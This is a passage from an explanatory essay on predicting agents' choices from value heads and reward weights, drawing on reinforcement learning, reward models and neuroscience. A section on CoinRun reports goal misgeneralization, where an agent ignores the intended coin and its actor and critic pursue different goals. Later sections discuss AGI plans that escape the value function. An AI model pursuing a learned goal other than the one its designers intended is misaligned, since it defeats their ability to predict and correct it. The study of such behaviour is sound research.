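where Q is the average value found so far after move a, P is the policy's probability for that move, N(s, a) is how many simulations have tried it, the sum counts visits to all the moves, and c is a constant. The second term directs the search towards moves that the policy favours and the search has rarely tried. AlphaZero then chooses its real move according to the visit counts.

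Suppose the policy gives one move a probability of 98% and another 2%, and their value estimates are always 0.2 and 0.6. With c set to 1 and Q starting at 0, the search tries the first move 185 times before it tries the second. The second move's higher value then quickly attracts visits, but it needs 186 to overtake the first. With 100 simulations, the program never tries the better move. With 300, it has tried the better move but still chooses the other, and with 400 it chooses the better one. If such a program had separate heads, changing their weights would immediately affect the values in every simulation, but an outdated policy could still keep the search away from the best move.

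In ordinary actor-critic training, the policy (the actor) chooses actions without using the critic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the critic a "learned measuring instrument", which estimates whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. Training then makes better-than-expected actions more likely. *Bi-Level Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* (2025) describes the critic's only purpose as helping the actor. Deleting the critic after training would not change the agent's behavior.

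Suppose an actor trained while hungry goes to eat 95% of the time and naps otherwise. The designer then changes the food weight from 1 to −0.2, so eating now totals −0.3 and napping 1.5. An observer who reads the totals expects a nap, but the actor still goes to eat 95% of the time. Giving the actor a hunger input wouldn't help, because the designer changed the critic's weights, not the agent's hunger.

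The heads can still strongly affect the actor during training. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) compares critics for a single actor that learned to balance a pole at two levels of gravity, weak and strong. A critic with one output learned a value between those of the two levels, while a critic with a separate head for each level learned both values. Suppose a typical attempt earns 100 under weak gravity and 20 under strong gravity, and the shared critic predicts 60. An ordinary action then seems 40 better than expected under weak gravity and 40 worse under strong gravity, so the actor learns from misleading errors. The separate heads improved learning only when each one received data from its own level. These heads represent levels rather than needs, but a head for a need would also influence an actor indirectly, through the errors the actor learns from.

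### An actor and a critic with different goals

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found an agent whose critic was a misleading guide to where the agent was going. They trained the agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

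The critic didn't assign value to the coin either. Langosco and colleagues compared its output for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The output was much higher near the end of a level, but the coin made no discernible difference.

So far the actor and the critic could have shared a mistaken goal. To test whether the agent was trying to reach the end wall or just moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The critic's output peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an observer would expect the agent to stop there, or at least to come back. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went straight through and kept moving right. They conclude that the actor had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value the wall.

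The critic's estimates beyond the wall may be low because the agent had never been there in training. The result matters for prediction because an observer most needs help when a situation is new. An agent that used the same critic to choose each step would probably have stayed at the wall. Langosco and colleagues point out that a mismatch like this could lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one.

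### Measuring how far policy and value disagree

Grupen and colleagues looked for similar contradictions inside AlphaZero. They trained it on Connect Four and on standard and larger versions of noughts and crosses, all of which have known solutions. In the standard version of noughts and crosses, it soon played perfectly with the help of search. Yet for some positions its network chose the winning move while estimating that the position was lost. The value errors were largest in positions it had rarely or never seen in training. Training rewards the network separately for good moves and accurate values, and doesn't require the two to be consistent.

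Grupen and colleagues measured the disagreement by building a second policy that looks one move ahead and prefers moves leading to positions with higher estimated values. They then calculated the KL divergence between the two policies, a standard measure of how different two sets of probabilities are, which is zero when the sets are identical. They reduced this divergence by up to 76% by making the agent sometimes choose moves by value during training and changing its training data.

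The divergence can be large even when both policies prefer the same move, which limits its use for predicting choices. The second policy gives each move a probability proportional to e^v, where v is the move's estimated value and lies between −1 and 1. Suppose one of nine moves wins, the other eight lose, and the network correctly values the winning move at 1 and the others at −1. The second policy then gives the winning move a probability of only 48%. If the first policy gives it 100%, the divergence is 0.73, although both rank the winning move first. An observer would learn more from how often the two policies prefer different moves.

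*Neural Actor-Critic Methods for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs* (2025) measures another kind of disagreement in continuous control problems, between the critic's estimate and the return the actor achieves in simulation. The two mostly match well, which suggests that the critic is a good forecast of the actor's return. But a critic can accurately forecast the return of an actor that takes poor actions, so a good match doesn't mean that the actor takes the action the critic would rank highest. In one comparison of two problems, the actor's actions were much closer to the ideal in the problem with the larger gap between the actor's simulated return and the true value.

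### When need acts on the action pathways

An actor can sometimes respond to a new need without retraining. In some models of the basal ganglia, dopamine changes the balance between the benefits and costs the actor has learned for an action. Dopamine excites the Go pathway, which promotes the action, and inhibits the NoGo pathway, which opposes it.

Van Swieten and Bogacz, whose formula for the value of a meal has a benefit that grows with need and a fixed penalty, suggest how this circuit could compute it. As van Swieten and Bogacz write it, the support for an action is

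T = D · G − (1 − D) · N

where G is the strength of the Go pathway, N is the strength of the NoGo pathway, and D is the dopamine level on a scale from 0 to 1. A need of m sets D to m/(1 + m). For a meal of size 2, learning should bring both G and N to 2. At a need of 3, D is 0.75 and T is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the animal eats. At a need of 0.5, D is one third and T is about −0.67, so it doesn't. The actor's response changes as soon as the need does, and an observer can predict it from G, N and D without consulting a separate critic.

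Van Swieten and Bogacz model only one need, and the formula fails if a single dopamine level serves several. Suppose a drink of size 3 is also available, with a G of 3 and an N of 4.5. The animal's need for food is 3 and its need for water is 0. At the same D of 0.75, the drink gets 2.25 − 1.125 = 1.125, which beats the meal's 1, so the animal drinks even though it is hungry, not thirsty. The brain could avoid this by sending a separate signal for each need, or by having hunger make the cortex propose only food. In the second case, the choice would again depend on the proposals.

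Their circuit resembles Collins and Frank's model of 2014, called Opponent Actor Learning (OpAL). Jaskir and Frank (2023), in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency*, describe how its critic calculates a prediction error δ, which trains the two pathways:

G ← G + αGδ

N ← N − αNδ

where α is the learning rate. A good surprise strengthens Go and weakens NoGo, and a disappointment does the reverse. The model then chooses between actions by comparing (1 + ρ)G − (1 − ρ)N, where ρ depends on the dopamine level. As Moeller and Bogacz (2018) note in *Learning the payoffs and costs of actions*, these decisions depend on payoff, cost and motivational state, and not on a single learned value.

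Suppose a bold action has a G of 3 and an N of 2, and a safe one has a G of 1.5 and an N of 0.8. At a ρ of 0 they score 1 and 0.7, so the agent favors the bold action. At a ρ of −0.5 they score −1.5 and −0.45, so it favors the safe one. This is how OpAL explains the finding, described in *A Dual Role Hypothesis of the Cortico-Basal-Ganglia Pathways*, that animals with depleted dopamine switch from options with large benefits and large drawbacks to options with small ones.

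In the original OpAL, the actors' strengths, G and N, can also shrink while the critic's estimate stays correct. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability and the critic has correctly learned 0.5. The errors are then +0.5 and −0.5 equally often. With a learning rate of 0.1, one error of each kind multiplies G by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, and N shrinks by the same factor. After 1,000 trials, both have fallen to about 29% of their starting strength. The differences between actions shrink too, so the model's choices become more random. Jaskir and Frank correct this in a revised version, OpAL*, partly by lowering the learning rates as the agent becomes more certain.

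In OpAL*, ρ rises when the agent has recently been earning rewards often and falls when rewards are scarce. Two equally hungry agents with the same learned pathways could choose differently because one has recently had better luck. Researchers also disagree about what the pathways encode. *Many roads to minimizing regret* (Hewson, Jaskir and Frank, 2025) compares OpAL* with a rival model in which the two pathways represent the average reward and how much rewards vary, and dopamine's response to novelty encourages exploration. An observer would interpret the same rise in dopamine differently under each model.

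### Would the agent reject its old ideas?

In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (2021), Byrnes acknowledges that changing the weights in his design would leave the policy unchanged. He says old ideas would still occur to the agent, but it would find them unappealing and drop them. For instance, someone who no longer cares about being admired would still think of watching football, but wouldn't do it.

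This assumes that the agent evaluates the idea with the new weights before acting, and that a poor evaluation is enough to stop it. Ordinary actor-critic agents don't meet the first condition because they choose actions without using the critic's output. Herd and colleagues' model sometimes fails the second, since its Actor can accept a plan with a low predicted value. A researcher could test Byrnes's claim for a brain-like agent by changing a weight, giving the agent plenty of time to think, and recording the new total for each idea. The claim would be wrong if the agent kept acting on ideas with lower totals than others it had just considered.

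An idea can also lose most of its value and still be mildly attractive. In the earlier football example, removing the reward for admiration cut the value of watching a match from 3.5 to 0.5. In Byrnes's model, the brain discards a thought when it gets a strongly negative signal, but 0.5 is slightly positive. The agent might still watch the match if nothing better came to mind. Even if it rejected football, an observer couldn't infer from that what it would do instead. The reply is therefore more convincing about what the agent will stop doing than about what it will do next. Byrnes was mainly concerned with stopping unwanted behaviour, so a dependable veto may be enough for his purpose.

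He also argues that AGI is dangerous mainly when it comes up with clever ideas its programmers hadn't thought of, and that such planning would almost certainly use the value function. He limits the claim to brain-like designs, where it is plausible. A policy can suggest familiar steps from experience, but an agent that combines them in a new way must be able to tell good combinations from bad ones.

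However, the policy itself could contain that means of judging. Langosco and colleagues mention that training could produce a network with its own internal optimisation process, though their experiments don't demonstrate one. Such a network could generate plans and judge them by a standard it had learned earlier, which changing the critic's weights wouldn't alter. The CoinRun agent is a milder example. It navigated unfamiliar levels without using its critic, but running and jumping to the right may not require much planning.

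An agent might also consult its values only once, at the start. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026) argues that people often use value to choose a rule of thumb and then use the rule to choose among the options. Someone might decide that it's worth buying whatever a trusted friend recommends, and then buy it without comparing the alternatives. If an AGI used its value function to choose a planning method in this way, the current weights might have no influence on the individual steps. An observer would have to check at which points in a plan the agent consults its values.

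The most direct test would be to disconnect the value heads while an agent works on unfamiliar problems. Byrnes would be right about that agent if it could no longer find good new plans, and wrong if it planned as well as before. Removing AlphaZero's search is a rough version of this test, because it stops the program from using its value estimates to choose moves. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that the policy network alone plays less than perfectly. But removing search takes away both lookahead and the value estimates, so this test can't show how much each loss weakens play.

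## Tests of predicting choices from values and weights

Few researchers have directly tested whether an observer can use an agent's value heads to predict its choices. Disconnecting the heads wouldn't test this, because it would show only whether the agent needs them to plan. In the closest experiments, people tried to predict a game-playing agent's moves after seeing its separate values, and neuroscientists compared how well hunger, thirst and brain activity predicted whether a mouse would take food or water next.

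### Splitting a preference into reasons

Juozapaitis and colleagues explain why an agent prefers one action to another by subtracting each head's output for the second action from its output for the first. They call the resulting set of differences a "reward difference explanation". Positive differences are reasons for the preference, and negative ones are reasons against it. Suppose an agent is choosing between eating by the river and eating in its burrow, and the weighted differences (river minus burrow) are +6 for food, +3 for water, +1 for company, −7 for danger and −0.5 for effort. They sum to +2.5, so the agent prefers the river.

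Such a list gets long when there are many components, so they also define a shorter version. It includes the smallest set of positive reasons that outweighs all the negative ones. Here the negatives total 7.5, so food alone, at 6, isn't enough, but food and water together make 9. The short version also includes the fewest negative reasons needed to show why both positives are necessary. Danger alone outweighs food, so the explanation is that food and water together make up for the danger.

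The differences also show what would reverse the choice. If water had no weight, the river's sum would be 0.5 below the burrow's, so the agent should prefer the burrow if the weight on water falls below a sixth of its present level. This holds only if the agent chooses by comparing the sums. Juozapaitis and colleagues' agents do, but their case studies were about finding faults in an agent, and nobody had to predict its choices.

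### Asking people for the next move

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, asked 124 people with no training in AI to predict an agent's choices in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to attack one of four map quadrants, which contained enemies, friendly forts or towns. The agent had six heads, including one for damage to enemy forts and one for damage to friendly forts, and always chose the action with the highest total across them.

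One group saw only the game and the score. Another also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's estimates. A third group saw bar charts of the six head outputs for each action, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars.

Participants looked at the map and said what the agent would attack and why before they saw its action and the explanation. If they had seen the bars for that decision first, they could have added up each action's outputs and predicted correctly every time. The study therefore tested whether people could learn enough from earlier bars to predict what the agent would do in a new situation.

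There was little sign that people could predict the choices. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved over time. At four decisions, at least 75% of the people who saw no explanations predicted correctly. At two others, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing, and at one of these, everyone who had seen only the bars was wrong.

Participants often relied on rules of thumb that the agent didn't follow. At the two hardest decisions, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of its kind. One participant wrongly picked a fort because it had the lowest health. At another decision, 77% expected the agent to attack an enemy tank because the tank was weak or threatened a friend, but the agent attacked elsewhere. Of those who predicted this decision correctly, 68% had seen bars. This only hints that the bars helped, since about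 half of all participants had seen them.

More information sometimes made predictions worse. At three decisions, people who had seen both displays were the least accurate and people who had seen neither were the most accurate. Some people who had seen both tried to take everything into account. As a group, those who had seen both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

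Participants who had seen the bars did score significantly higher when asked at the end to explain in their own words how the agent made decisions. Eight of them noticed that the heads predicted heavy losses from harming friends even when the agent was attacking enemies, a fault that nobody who hadn't seen the bars noticed. The agent had learned by Sarsa, so its values still reflected the friends it had attacked at random during training. But the trained agent appeared never to attack a friend when it had an alternative, so knowing about the fault would have helped little in predicting its moves.

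### Giving credit for near misses

Scoring each prediction as right or wrong discards information, because the agent may have rated a wrong guess nearly as highly as its actual choice. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, suggest measuring the loss in value, which is the agent's estimate for the action it took minus its estimate for the action the person predicted. At the first decision in the strategy game, the agent's totals for the four actions were 31, −28, −284 and −313. The loss would be 59 for a person who predicted the second-best action and 344 for one who predicted the worst. They also measure the loss in rank, which would be 1 for the second-best action and 3 for the worst.

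In a reanalysis of the strategy game data, neither measure differed significantly between the groups. The original right-or-wrong analysis had shown no significant difference either. The bars may still have been useful for prediction, because each group had only about 30 people, and decisions that nearly everyone gets right or nearly everyone gets wrong can't reveal much difference between groups.

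Koujalgi and colleagues also had 86 people predict four moves by an agent playing a four-in-a-row game on a board of 36 squares. On the four moves, 10, 3, 3 and 80 people named the exact square. On the second move, 62% chose the same wrong square, which was among the agent's top four, so counting only exact answers greatly understated what they knew. With partial credit, the only significant difference the researchers found was that people who had seen a particular pair of displays did worse on the first move. This could easily be chance, given how many comparisons they made. The displays showed one overall score per square, so the experiment didn't test predicting from separate values.

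### Identifying an agent's priorities

Several later studies asked people about an agent's priorities instead of its next action. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained simulated drivers on different rewards. One driver earned 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for moving to the right-hand lane, while another earned 1, 3 and 8 for the same actions. They also trained agents to play Pac-Man. Participants who saw reward-decomposition bars were better at identifying what each agent prioritised. Showing the bars helped more than selecting especially important moments to show.

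Weights alone can mislead an observer, as one of the Pac-Man agents shows. It gave all its rewards equal weight. A normal pill was worth 1 point, a power pill 5 and a ghost at least 20, but the agent concentrated on normal pills because the maze was full of them. An observer who knew only the points and the weights would probably have expected it to chase ghosts. The heads are a better guide because they include how much of each reward the agent is likely to get.

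However, Septon and colleagues had decided which answers were correct by studying the Pac-Man agents' head outputs as well as their actions, so the bars partly contained the answers. They also trained each head on its own best next action, the method that had misled Juozapaitis and colleagues about the gold.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) reports two studies, of 115 and 49 people, that combined reward decomposition with explanations of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Participants again had to say which of two reward components an agent preferred. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several more projects that combine reward decomposition with other explanations. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends separate value estimates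 to actor-critic agents, to help designers find out why learning failed.

Knowing a driver's priorities may not be enough to predict its next move. A driver that values speed most may still stay in its lane if the other lane is only slightly faster and carries a higher risk of crashing.

### Reward models that weight several qualities

Some reward models, which predict how highly people would rate a language model's response, also use a weighted sum. Developers use their scores to train the language model. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, introduced ArmoRM in 2024, a reward model that scores a response on 19 qualities, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and verbosity. A small network reads the prompt and sets the weights, so safety can count for more in a question about explosives than in a request for a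 poem. The prompt plays the role that bodily state plays in an animal. Dorka's *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, from later that year, describes a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores instead of a single number.

An observer who reads these scores and weights may be able to predict which of two responses people will prefer. Predicting what the language model will write is harder, because the reward model only judges finished responses. In a common form of training, the language model gains from high scores but pays a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. If this training works perfectly, the probability of a response y is proportional to

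p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where p₀ is its original probability, r is its score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 1. One response has a score of 2 and an original probability of 1%, and another has a score of 1 and an original probability of 50%. After training, the second is still about 18 times as likely as the first. An observer who knew only the scores would bet on the wrong response.

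The scores are more useful if a system generates several responses and returns the one with the highest score. The observer can then predict which of those responses it will return, but can't tell from the scores which responses it will generate.

### Mice that are both hungry and thirsty

*Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (Richman, Ticea and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment from Liqun Luo's laboratory at Stanford that compared needs with other predictors of choice. The researchers deprived mice of food and water, held their heads in place, and put two spouts within equal reach, one for water and one for a salted liquid food. After one smell, the mouse received water or food from whichever spout it licked first. After a different smell, neither was available. Each session lasted hundreds of trials, until the mice wanted no more of either.

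The mice made long runs of the same choice and then suddenly switched. Runs averaged about 16 choices, estimated from the distribution of run lengths in 22 sessions with 15 mice. When hunger and thirst were roughly equal, mice repeated their previous choice more than 90% of the time. If they had simply satisfied the greater need each time, they would instead have evened out their hunger and thirst and then alternated regularly.

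Thirstier mice were more likely to choose water, but the previous choice predicted the next one significantly better than thirst and hunger did. This was true even though the researchers defined thirst and hunger by how much water and food the mouse would go on to take before it stopped, which an observer couldn't know at the time of the choice. When the two needs were balanced, predictions based on them alone could be little better than guesses. Always predicting a repeat would be right most of the time but would miss every switch.

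The researchers also recorded from many brain regions in seven mice. About 20% of the neurons carried information about the mouse's next choice in the second before the smell appeared, and together the recorded neurons predicted that choice accurately. At that point, the mouse didn't know when a smell would come or whether it would signal food and water or nothing.

This activity does not seem to have been just a trace of the previous reward, because it predicted the next choice about equally well whether or not the mouse had been rewarded on the previous trial. It also became less predictive just before a switch, whereas a trace of the last reward should have looked the same before a switch as before a repeat.

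### A goal that drifts

Richman and colleagues explain the runs with a model in which the mouse's brain state moves around a landscape with wells for food, water and other needs. Hunger deepens the food well and thirst deepens the water well. At each moment the state moves downhill but also gets a random push:

change in position = pull of the slope + random push

The state's position when the smell arrives determines what the mouse chooses. The state usually stays in one well for a while, which produces a run of the same choice. Now and then the random pushes carry it over the ridge into another well, and the choice changes. Drinking makes the water well shallower and so easier to escape, but it doesn't determine when the state will escape.

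According to the model, a mouse is more likely to switch after a longer wait even if its needs haven't changed, and the data supported this. Suppose the needs are equal and the state crosses between the food and water wells at a rate of 2% per second in each direction. The chance that the state is in the other well is about 9% after 5 seconds, 28% after 20 seconds and 45% after a minute. Knowing the state from a minute earlier would therefore add almost nothing to a prediction based on the needs alone.

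In another experiment, the researchers used light to activate thirst neurons for 10 seconds in mice that were hungry but not thirsty. The mice sometimes switched from food to water, and when they did, they kept choosing water for at least 10 seconds after the stimulation ended. In the model, stimulation temporarily deepens the well that represents water, which makes a switch more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

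This is evidence against calculating the weights directly from hunger and thirst. It is weaker evidence against the weighted sum itself, because nobody measured separate food and water predictions or the weights the brain applied to them. If those weights fluctuate slowly and at random, the mouse could still choose the higher sum every time. The landscape model implies that even knowing the weights exactly wouldn't be enough to predict the choice, because the state's position can't be inferred from the depths of the wells. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to record signals for the weights separately from the activity that predicts the choice.

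In The Transmitter's *Should I stay (and eat) or should I go?*, the neuroscientist Nicholas Betley notes that the model omits influences such as immediate threats and pain. His group found that hungry mice spent less time licking an inflamed paw but reacted normally to brief pain from heat or pressure. A weighted sum could explain this only if the two kinds of pain had separate heads, or if the weight on pain depended on more than hunger.

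### Whether people add up attributes

Some studies of food choice suggest that people combine a food's attributes into an overall value. In *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System* (Hare, Camerer and Rangel, 2009), dieters rated foods for taste and health and then chose between them. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex reflected both ratings in people who showed self-control, but only taste in those who didn't. *Elucidating the Underlying Components of Food Valuation in the Human Orbitofrontal Cortex* (Suzuki, Cross and O'Doherty, 2017) found that people's beliefs about a food's fat, carbohydrate, protein and vitamin content helped predict how much they would pay for it. A weighted sum describes both results well, but that doesn't mean the brain calculates one.

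In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv argue that people and animals may usually choose without calculating values. By "value" they mean a single number for an item's worth, on a scale common to everything from oranges to cars. They accept that the brain can calculate such numbers when it has to, but doubt that it does so by default.

They argue in part that simpler rules can account for many choices. In laboratory studies, people who can decide what information to see tend to compare all the options on one attribute before looking at the next. Someone choosing a flat might compare rents first and consider size only if the rents are similar. Some rules can also lead people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no fixed set of overall values can explain.

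A person who compares flats one attribute at a time may still be using a weighted sum. Adding the weighted differences in rent and size gives the same answer as valuing each flat separately and comparing the totals. Other rules, such as choosing the flat that is better on the most attributes, can give different answers. Suppose one flat scores 9, 4 and 4 for rent, size and location, and another scores 5 on each. With equal weights, the first has the higher total, 17 to 15, but the second is better on size and location. An observer who used the sum would wrongly predict that someone following the other rule would choose the first flat.

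Hayden and Niv also question the evidence from neurons that seem to signal value. In one early experiment, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv take this as a sign of preference between the available options. As a stricter test, they suggest combining two offers of 0.05 ml of juice in a way the animal hasn't seen before, and checking whether its neurons respond as they do to a single offer of 0.10 ml. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had tried this.

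Their alternative is that the brain learns a policy directly. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An actor might end up always choosing the third, with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. You couldn't tell from these tendencies that the fourth action is just as good, or that the second is better than the first. The critic here learns how good each situation is, but not the value of each action.

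Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in which people learned about one pair of options that brought gains and another that brought losses. Later, people tended to choose the better losing option over the worse winning one. According to Hayden and Niv, learning values can't explain this, but learning which option to prefer within each pair can.

That conclusion seems too strong, because people might store values relative to the average for each pair. Suppose the winning options are worth 0.75 and 0.25 on average, and the losing ones −0.25 and −0.75. The pair averages are then 0.5 and −0.5, so the worse winning option has a relative value of −0.25 and the better losing option has one of +0.25. Someone who compared these relative values would make the same mistake without having learned a policy directly. Hayden and Niv accept that values adjusted to their context could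 explain some other effects of context on choice. Value may also matter earlier, if people use it to pick a rule of thumb, as *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* argues.

An artificial agent with explicit heads computes separate values, but given Hayden and Niv's objection, it may not use them to choose.

### A test for an agent with readable heads

Researchers could train an agent on some combinations of weights, then test whether an observer can predict each of its choices under combinations it wasn't trained on. The new combinations should include mixtures of familiar levels and at least one change of sign, like the change that made salt attractive to salt-deprived rats. Barreto and colleagues have already tested their agents on new weights, but they measured how much reward the agents collected, not whether an observer could predict their choices.

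Before every decision, the researchers would record the head outputs for all the available actions, the weights, the policy's probabilities and, if possible, the options the agent considers. They would then compare several predictions of the same choice:

- the action with the highest weighted sum
- the action that a scalar critic, which has a single output, rates highest
- the action to which the policy gives the highest probability
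- the action the agent took last time

The tests should include a scalar critic that receives the weights as an input and one that doesn't. If the critic that receives the weights predicts choices on new weights as well as the separate heads do, the heads may still help to explain the agent but aren't necessary for predicting it. Comparing the predictions with the policy's own probabilities shows how much they could improve. If the agent draws its actions from those probabilities, no prediction from values can reliably beat them.

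Overall accuracy could hide the most important differences between predictions. Suppose a change of weight alters the best action in only 10% of situations. If the agent follows the new sum perfectly, predictions from the old weights will still be right 90% of the time. The researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for decisions on which the predictions disagree. Loss in value would add useful detail, but it shouldn't be the main measure because it relies on the values being tested. If the agent picks an action it rates poorly, an observer who predicted the highest-rated action would get a negative loss.

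Next, the researchers would change one weight abruptly. They could restart the same saved agent several hundred times and calculate how often the sum predicts its first decision after the change, its second, and so on. They would then measure the delay, which is the number of decisions before accuracy returns to about its previous level. If the agent chooses by the sum, there should be no delay, even with learning switched off.

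A delay could have several causes. Suppose an agent has stored a single value for each action, 4.5 for eating and 1.5 for napping, and a drop in the food weight makes each meal worth −0.3. With a learning rate of 0.1, it will eat ten more times before it prefers the nap. Another agent might evaluate both plans correctly but think of the nap in only one decision out of 20. It could take about as long to have its first nap, so the length of the delay wouldn't identify the cause, though further checks could.

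| Check after the weight changes | Stored overall values | Habit from repetition | Missing proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer the newly best action explicitly | Agent keeps its old choice | Agent keeps its old choice if it must act fast | Agent switches at once |
| Allow more time before acting | Little change | Agent switches more often | Agent switches more often as more options come to mind |
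| Compare an action practised often for small rewards with one practised rarely for large rewards | Agent favours the one with large rewards | Agent favours the one it practised more | Agent takes whichever has the higher present sum, once both come to mind |

The last check requires two old actions that are about equally poor under the new weights, so that present values don't decide between them in the first two cases. The causes can also occur together. For instance, an agent might need both information about the nap and more time to overcome its habit of eating.

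If none of these checks changes the agent's behaviour, the agent may not be using the heads. To test this, the researchers could replace the head outputs with arbitrary numbers just before a decision. The agent's choices would change to match the new sum if it chooses by the sum, but not if its actor ignores the critic.

The prediction based on the last choice matters because the mice's goals seem to carry over between decisions and drift over time. If it predicts choices better than the sum does, even when the agent has considered every option and has plenty of time, the agent may also be carrying a goal over from one decision to the next. The researchers could test this by varying the wait between decisions while holding the weights constant. If the agent's goal drifts in the same way, the agent should switch more often after longer waits.
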